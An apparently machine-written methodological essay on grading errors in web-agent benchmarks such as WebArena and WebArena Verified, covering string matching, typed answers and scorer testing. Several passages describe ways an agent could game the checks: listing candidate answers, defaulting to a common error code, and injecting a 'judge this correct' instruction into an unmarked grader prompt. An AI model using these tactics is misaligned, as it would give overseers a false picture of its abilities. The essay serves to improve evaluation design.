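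The paper gives two different explanations for the 5.2%. Its summary of findings cites both WebArena's lack of protection against listing answers and its use of an unvalidated model grader, while its introduction attributes the figure to string matching problems alone. The detailed case study describes weaknesses in exact match, substring matching and the grader, but its only worked example is the grader accepting 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63. The case study does not give separate figures for substring matching and the grader.

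Zhu and colleagues also don't explain in the case study how they calculated the range, although they do describe the trivial agents behind their τ-bench figures. They say they computed their metrics against a fixed set of manual annotations, but they don't say who annotated the WebArena runs, how many runs there were or which agents produced them. A reader therefore can't tell whether the lower and upper figures come from different agents, groups of tasks or assumptions.

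The evidence on the grader is inconsistent too. The paper's summary lists missing validation among WebArena's faults, but the item-by-item assessment credits WebArena with measuring the grader's accuracy. The original WebArena paper reports 39 correct verdicts out of 40, which is a form of validation, though a small one.

An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, which falls inside the range, but none of those passes are real successes. A working agent attempts many of the impossible tasks and fails them, so it gets only some of those undeserved passes. An agent built to list answers can get more undeserved passes.

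*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the same research, gives the range as 1.6–5.2% in absolute terms and calls it "misestimation". That word covers errors in either direction and fits the case study better, because exact match lowers scores when it fails to recognize alternative wordings. *WebArena Verified*, whose corrected checks produce different scores, also says that WebArena's evaluation can misestimate performance.

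The 5.2% figure suggests that WebArena accepts some wrong answers, and the research describes specific ways this can happen. The figure is weak evidence of how much a particular agent gains from substring matching.

### Human judgements of question-answering systems

In a human review of 1,000 answers from Jiang and colleagues' s3 system, exact match rejected 84.2% of the correct answers, several times the false-negative rates in the WebArena-Lite audit. Much of the difference probably comes from style, because the model that writes s3's answers was not trained to copy the short wording of a reference answer. The WebArena-Lite audit also covered tasks in which the agent had to change a site, where a long answer would not cause a rejection.

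The lenient check rejected only 3.6% of the correct answers, which is good evidence that it accepts different wordings. To show that it isn't too lenient, Jiang and colleagues would also have to report how often it accepted answers that the annotators judged wrong.

### Why the estimates point in different directions

The table sets the results side by side.

| Source | What people reviewed | Errors the review could find | Result |
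|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | 1,302 accepted and rejected runs | Both kinds | Rules tend to understate success |
| Gan and colleagues | 468 rejected runs | False negatives | 15.5–24.6% of successes missed |
| *Agentic Reward Modeling* | Accepted runs, then rejected runs | Both kinds | No false positives, some false negatives |
| *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* | 37 WebArena episodes | Passes due to leftover site state | None found |
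| Zhu and colleagues | Sample not described | Unclear | 1.4–5.2% overestimate |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 answers | False negatives, from the published shares | Exact match missed 84.2%, the lenient check 3.6% |

The reviews disagree partly because they were designed differently. Gan and colleagues could find only scores that were too low, while Zhu and colleagues looked for ways a benchmark gives credit too easily. The best evidence about the overall direction comes from the two reviews that read both accepted and rejected runs. Both found more false negatives than false positives, but neither separates errors in matching answer strings from other errors.

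Error rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Exact match and rigid state checks mostly cause false negatives (good work marked wrong), while substring checks and impossible tasks cause false positives (bad work marked right). A sample with many answers that are yes, no or a small number will produce more false positives than one with many product names.

Under the pass-rate formula, the same check can overstate a weak agent's success rate and understate a strong agent's, so audits of the two could correctly reach opposite conclusions. With a false-negative rate of 20%, close to the average in the WebArena-Lite audit, and an illustrative false-positive rate of 5%, the errors would cancel at a true success rate of 20%. GPT-5.5's corrected scores of 35% to 38% are well above that point, so a check with these error rates would understate them.

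### Do the rankings change?

In the WebArena-Lite audit, the order of the four settings survived, except that review broke a tie. The gaps between settings changed more.

| Comparison | Difference before review | Difference after review |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the guide, 15 steps | 0 tasks | +3 tasks |
| Adding the guide, 25 steps | +8 tasks | +6 tasks |
| Going from 15 to 25 steps, notes only | −6 tasks | −1 task |
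| Going from 15 to 25 steps, notes and guide | +2 tasks | +2 tasks |

In the original scores, the agent without a guide appeared to do worse with ten extra steps, but this effect almost disappeared after review. The guide's benefit is also uncertain. Paired tests on the reviewed scores gave p-values of 0.549 at 15 steps and 0.392 at 25, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

Correcting only some agents' scores can distort a comparison. Gan and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model, which passed 31 tasks with notes and 25 steps, but they didn't review its failures. The comparable GPT-5.5 run passed 43 before review and 57 after it. Comparing the reviewed 57 with the unreviewed 31 would widen GPT-5.5's lead from 12 tasks to 26, although the same strict rules may also have rejected some of the Qwen model's successes. The audit therefore keeps reviewed and unreviewed scores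 separate.

Rankings are likely to change more when agents phrase their answers differently. For example, an untrained model overtook Search-R1 on three of six datasets under Jiang and colleagues' lenient check.

Small grading errors can also change leaderboard rankings, because neighbouring systems often have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues estimate that scores on SWE-bench, where agents fix software bugs and unit tests judge the result, are about two percentage points too high on average. Even so, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, stronger tests changed the ranking of 24% of agents on one version of the benchmark and 41% on another.

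Zhu and colleagues estimate how wrong references affect scores on BIRD, the database-query benchmark. A review of about 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They assume that a wrong reference reverses the verdict, and that this is equally likely for accepted and rejected answers. Under these assumptions, the top system's score falls from the published 74.9% to between 66.8% and 71.4%, and its rank could be anywhere from 1 to 13. If every reference were right, the same method would give a range of about 1 to 7. Wrong references widen the range of ranks because they shrink the gaps between systems' scores, while the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks stays about the same.

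The corrected score depends on where the errors are assumed to fall. If a wrong reference is equally likely to reverse the verdict on a truly correct answer and on a truly incorrect one, solving the pass-rate formula for the true score gives about 82% for the top system instead of 69%. The references' error rate isn't enough to choose between these figures. People have to judge the systems' own answers, including some that the check accepted and some that it rejected.

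## Stricter and typed matching

Designers call several different changes "stricter matching", and only some of them trade false positives against false negatives. The clearest example is requiring the answer to equal the reference instead of just containing it. With the same normalizer, every answer that equals the reference also contains it, so this change can remove false positives but not false negatives. Other changes can reduce both kinds of error because they alter how the agent answers, how the code parses the answer or what the reference is.

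| Change | Example | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality instead of inclusion | "Paris or Lyon" no longer passes against "Paris" | fewer | more |
| Declared answer format | The task asks for a list containing only the product name | little direct effect | fewer, unless agents break the format |
| Typed values | "$15 million" fails against "$1.5 million", and "1 hour 20 minutes" passes against "80 minutes" | fewer | fewer |
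| Corrected task or reference | The reference changes from 24 orders to 21 | fewer | fewer |

*WebArena Verified* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, makes all four changes to WebArena and also removes its model graders.

### A structured answer

WebArena Verified has the agent return a short JSON object, a standard text format with named fields, instead of a plain string. For the question about the best-selling product, ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* gives an answer with the task type "retrieve", the status "SUCCESS" and a one-item results list containing the product's name. Newer documentation calls this list the retrieved data.

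The task type can be retrieve, mutate (for changing data) or navigate. This field is meant to catch an agent that opens the right page but never reports the value on it. According to ServiceNow, the original benchmark could pass such an agent because it checked only the page.

The same field can also reject work that a user would accept. Suppose the task is only to open a page, and the agent opens the right one but gives up because it thinks it must also report a value and can't find one. ServiceNow considers it incorrect to pass this attempt.

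ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* requires all items in a list to have the same type. BenchJack's list of a thousand numbers and a few words such as "yes" would break this rule unless BenchJack wrote the numbers as strings. Even then, the list would fail because the reference for such a question has only one item.

The task itself specifies the format of the data. Task 10 was originally to find the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Agents interpreted "full address" differently, and ServiceNow quotes one that replied in a sentence with the street, town, county and country. The new version requires each airport's name, state and zip code, which makes the task slightly easier because the agent no longer has to find the street. The quoted reply was probably incomplete as well as hard to match, since it named only Buffalo's airport, while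 ServiceNow's example of a structured answer also includes Niagara Falls International.

### Values instead of strings

ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* lists 11 types, including currency, date, duration, distance, address and number. Each type has its own code for reading values. The currency code handles symbols and separators, the duration code parses "1h 30m", and the distance code converts common units to a single unit. Declaring the type prevents errors like those in GAIA's scorer, which can treat a number as a list if the reference answer contains a comma.

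In Task 108, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In ServiceNow's example, the agent writes "Jan" and "Feb" but spells out the other months. The code changes each month to its full lowercase name and each count to a decimal, so 12 becomes 12.0, and then compares the five month-count pairs with the reference. It saves the answer before and after normalization, which helps a designer find the cause of a wrong verdict.

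Typed matching still compares product names almost exactly, because the string type only trims spaces and adjusts capital letters. ServiceNow prints the best seller's name with a trademark sign, as "Quest Lumaflex™ Band". If a reference left out the sign, an agent that copied the name from the page would probably fail both the old and the new check.

A date such as 12/5/2023 also stays ambiguous unless the designer asks for a fixed form such as 2023-12-05.

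### Error codes in place of "N/A"

If a task is impossible, the agent must return one of five error codes, which cover a missing item, an action the site doesn't support, a lack of permission, invalid input and an unexpected fault. NOT_FOUND_ERROR is the natural choice for the shop with no published contact number. ServiceNow requires the code to match exactly and ignores any explanation the agent adds.

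ServiceNow's one-in-M estimate holds for random guesses, but an agent can do better by always choosing the most common code. If 60% of the impossible tasks had NOT_FOUND_ERROR as their reference, an agent that returned that code whenever it was stuck would be right on 60% of them, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five codes.

The codes also create a borderline case when, for example, a task asks for all reviews that mention a defect and there are none. ServiceNow's schema calls for an empty list when an agent finds no items, but it also defines NOT_FOUND_ERROR as the status for a search with no results. An agent could reasonably report success with an empty list or return the error. If the check accepts only one of these, the task should state which.

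### One task under the old and new checks

Suppose the task is to find the driving distance from a hotel to the airport, and the reference answer is 12 km. The table shows how four answers score under WebArena's two string rules and under a typed check that expects a list with one distance.

| Kind of answer | Agent's answer | Exact match | Required substring | Typed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
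| Correct and terse | 12 km | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct in a sentence | The drive is 12 km. | fail | pass | pass if the data field holds only "12 km" |
| List of candidates | 10 km, 11 km, 12 km, 13 km | fail | pass | fail |
| Correct in a different unit | 12,000 m | fail | fail | pass |

The format specifies where to put the value, and the agent doesn't need to write a sentence there. The typed check can therefore accept the second answer and reject the list. An agent that doesn't follow the format and submits only the sentence scores 0.

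The answer in metres passes because the conversion is exact, but an answer in miles may be rounded. If an agent rounds 7.456 miles to 7.5, its answer converts to 12.07 km, which only a check with a tolerance would accept. ServiceNow's list of types mentions a tolerance for coordinates but not for distances.

The designer also has to declare the right type. If a distance of 12 kilometres is stored as the plain number 12, the code has no unit to convert, so it will reject 12,000 from an agent that answered in metres and accept 12 from an agent that answered in miles.

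### How a stricter rule can reject fewer correct answers

Let v be the share of correct answers written differently from the reference, and u the share of those that the check fails to recognize. The false-negative rate is then

β = uv

An inclusion check lowers u, the share of differently written correct answers that the check misses. Stating the format lowers v, the share of correct answers that agents write differently from the reference. If v is 40% and an inclusion check has a u of 25%, the false-negative rate is 10%. If stating the format reduces v to 5%, a stricter check with a u of 80% has a false-negative rate of 4%.

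A required structure can also cause failures of its own. If a share f of otherwise correct runs breaks the structure, the rate becomes

β = f + (1 − f)uv

In this example, the stricter check still rejects fewer correct answers than the inclusion check as long as f is below 6.25%.

### The 11% reduction in false negatives

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives on the one baseline agent its developers evaluated. The abstract gives neither the original rate nor the new one, so the figure could be a relative reduction or a change in percentage points. The phrase "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" would normally mean a relative reduction, in which case about 89% of the false negatives would remain.

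A relative reduction of 11% in the false-negative rate would raise an agent's score much less than a reduction of 11 percentage points. If an agent truly succeeds on 300 of the 812 tasks and the original check rejects 60 of those successes, the false-negative rate is 20%, close to the rates that Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite. The relative reduction would recover about seven successes and raise the score by 0.8 percentage points, while the percentage-point reduction would recover 33 and raise it by 4.1.

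The abstract also doesn't separate the effect of the new checks from the effect of the repaired tasks. Correcting a wrong reference answer recovers successes under any matching rule. To separate the two effects, researchers could run an agent on the old and new tasks and score both sets of answers with both checks, after converting the answers to the format each check needs. People would then have to judge the answers to find the false negatives in each combination.

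The 11% figure covers only false negatives, so the agent's overall score could have risen or fallen. It also comes from a single agent. An agent that usually writes full sentences could gain much more from a stated format than one that already gives short answers.

### Objections and ServiceNow's replies

A structured answer tests whether the agent can follow a schema as well as use a website. ServiceNow replies that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, which is plausible, but the agent also has to choose the right task type and status. It can return the right value and still fail if it labels a retrieval as navigation.

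ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* shows part of the effect of this strictness. A reply that the code can't parse scores 0, but its status is "error" instead of "failure", and the summary counts errors separately. That count leaves out answers with valid syntax but the wrong task type. Because the saved results include both the agent's fields and the expected ones, a researcher can rescore the answers without the task type and see how many verdicts change.

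Open-ended questions fit this format poorly. One WebArena task required the agent to give the main criticisms of a product and the sentences that contained them. ServiceNow changed the task to listing the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. Code can compare those titles with a fixed list, but the agent now filters by rating instead of deciding what counts as a criticism, so it would miss a complaint in a four-star review.

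ServiceNow argues that objective questions give scores that don't vary from one grading run to the next. Using only such questions makes sense for a benchmark about navigating websites, but is a poor choice for testing how well agents understand what they read. Designers can instead keep the question and use model graders, as Andreux and colleagues did.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found that 19% of WebArena's tasks may need a language model to interpret text, for example to summarize reviews. Fixed answers are probably a poor fit for a smaller share of tasks, because a task can require careful reading and still have a short answer.

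Removing the graders also removes a way to cheat, because code that compares typed values does not follow instructions in the answer. Wang and colleagues found that WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the grader's prompt without marking where the answer starts or ends, so the answer can include an instruction to judge it correct.

Rewording the tasks makes old and new scores harder to compare, since an agent may do better only because the instructions are clearer. ServiceNow gives each task a revision number and stores checksums of the scoring code and dataset with the results, so researchers can tell whether two scores came from the same version. The version matters even for the harder subset of *WebArena Verified*, which has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in the released package.

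### Adoption and returns to string checks

Several projects used the new version in 2026. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used it because its references were audited and its scoring was reproducible. In a preliminary analysis for *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 randomly sampled tasks from the new version.

*Environment Maps* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, separate evaluation functions for each task, as in the original WebArena, wrongly passed some runs with formatting errors or invented information. The researchers caught these errors by inspecting the full record of network requests. This supports checking what the agent did as well as what it wrote, but it doesn't show how much typed matching contributed.

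Chow and colleagues used the revised tasks but with WebArena's original checks of answer strings and website states. Their agent, Baya, writes a program that calls a site's functions directly, so it can create a forum post without sending the browser request that WebArena Verified checks for. The agents in their comparison also returned answers in different formats.

They also turned WebArena's URL checks into string checks. If a task was to open a certain page, they required the agent to return text that appeared only on that page. This lets Baya pass those tasks without using a browser, but makes the tasks depend on string matching.

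For the conventional browser agents in the comparison, Chow and colleagues accepted a pass from either their own checks or WebArena Verified's, if the latter had a valid network record as evidence. Accepting either verdict can only raise a score, by correcting false negatives or adding false positives. Baya had only one way to pass, so this rule can't explain why it scored higher overall than the browser agents.

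Their work also suggests that the audit left some faulty tasks in place. They labelled 42 of the 623 single-site tasks (6.7%) bad or impossible because the instruction was unclear or even a fully capable browser agent couldn't complete the task reliably.

*TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, keeps WebArena's exact_match and must_include rules and strengthens them with normalization, number and list matching, and a rule for forbidden strings. A model grader handles only two subjective goals. The string rules agreed with the model grader on 99.87% of verdicts. This suggests the rules are reliable for ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence about negations and lists of candidates, which may be rare in such a sample.

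### Testing a check before release

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers has five items on string matching. A check that compares whole strings should accept equivalent expressions and allow redundant words. A substring check should handle negation and reject responses that list possible answers, and its reference answers should be too complex to guess.

In their 30-question checklist, Wang and colleagues also recommend handling commas, currency symbols and units explicitly in the scoring code, and testing the normalizer with inputs that should not match. The designer should keep these inputs in the scorer's automated tests so that a later code change can't reintroduce an old error unnoticed.

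For the task with the 12 km reference, a small set of tests could look like this:

| Test | Replies to submit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent correct answers | 12.0 km; 12 kilometres; 12,000 m | pass |
| Known-wrong answers | 1.2 km; 120 km; 12 miles | fail |
| Negation | It is not 12 km | fail |
| List | 10 km, 12 km | fail |
| Empty reply | nothing; an empty list | fail |

Under a typed check, the designer should submit the list both as separate items and as one string. A parser that takes the last distance in a string would accept "10 km, 12 km" even if the check requires exactly one item.

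Designers can produce many of the known-wrong answers automatically. Each WebArena template produces more than three tasks on average, with nearly the same wording. For example, the best seller of another year is a plausible wrong answer to the question about 2022. The designer can remove pairs of tasks that have the same answer, then submit each task's reference answer as a response to the other tasks from its template. Any pass points to a collision or an accidental substring match.

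Equivalent correct answers are harder to invent because agents phrase answers in ways a designer doesn't expect. It helps to run several agents with different styles, have people pick out the correct answers, and add the ones the checker rejected to the tests. Some of those rejections may be correct, for example if the agent ignored a unit that the task asked for.

Wang and colleagues recommend running a null agent on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. With a structured format, an empty reply fails simply because it isn't valid JSON, so the test is not very informative. The designer should also submit the shortest valid replies. WebArena Verified has three task types and six statuses, so there are 18 possible replies with no data.

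The most important of these is probably "retrieve" with NOT_FOUND_ERROR. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* explains that retrieval tasks may not need a check of network activity. If an impossible retrieval task has no such check, an agent could pass it by giving this reply without opening a page.

The score's denominator should include failed and crashed runs. ServiceNow's sample summary has 87 successes, 12 failures and one error, which gives a score of 87%. Leaving out the error would raise the score to 87.9%, and the increase would be much larger for an agent that often broke the format.

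WebArena Verified can also score saved runs without restarting the websites. After changing a check, a designer can rescore every saved run and read only those whose verdict changed. If the verdict changes for 30 of 812 runs, a person can review all 30 and count how many new verdicts are right.
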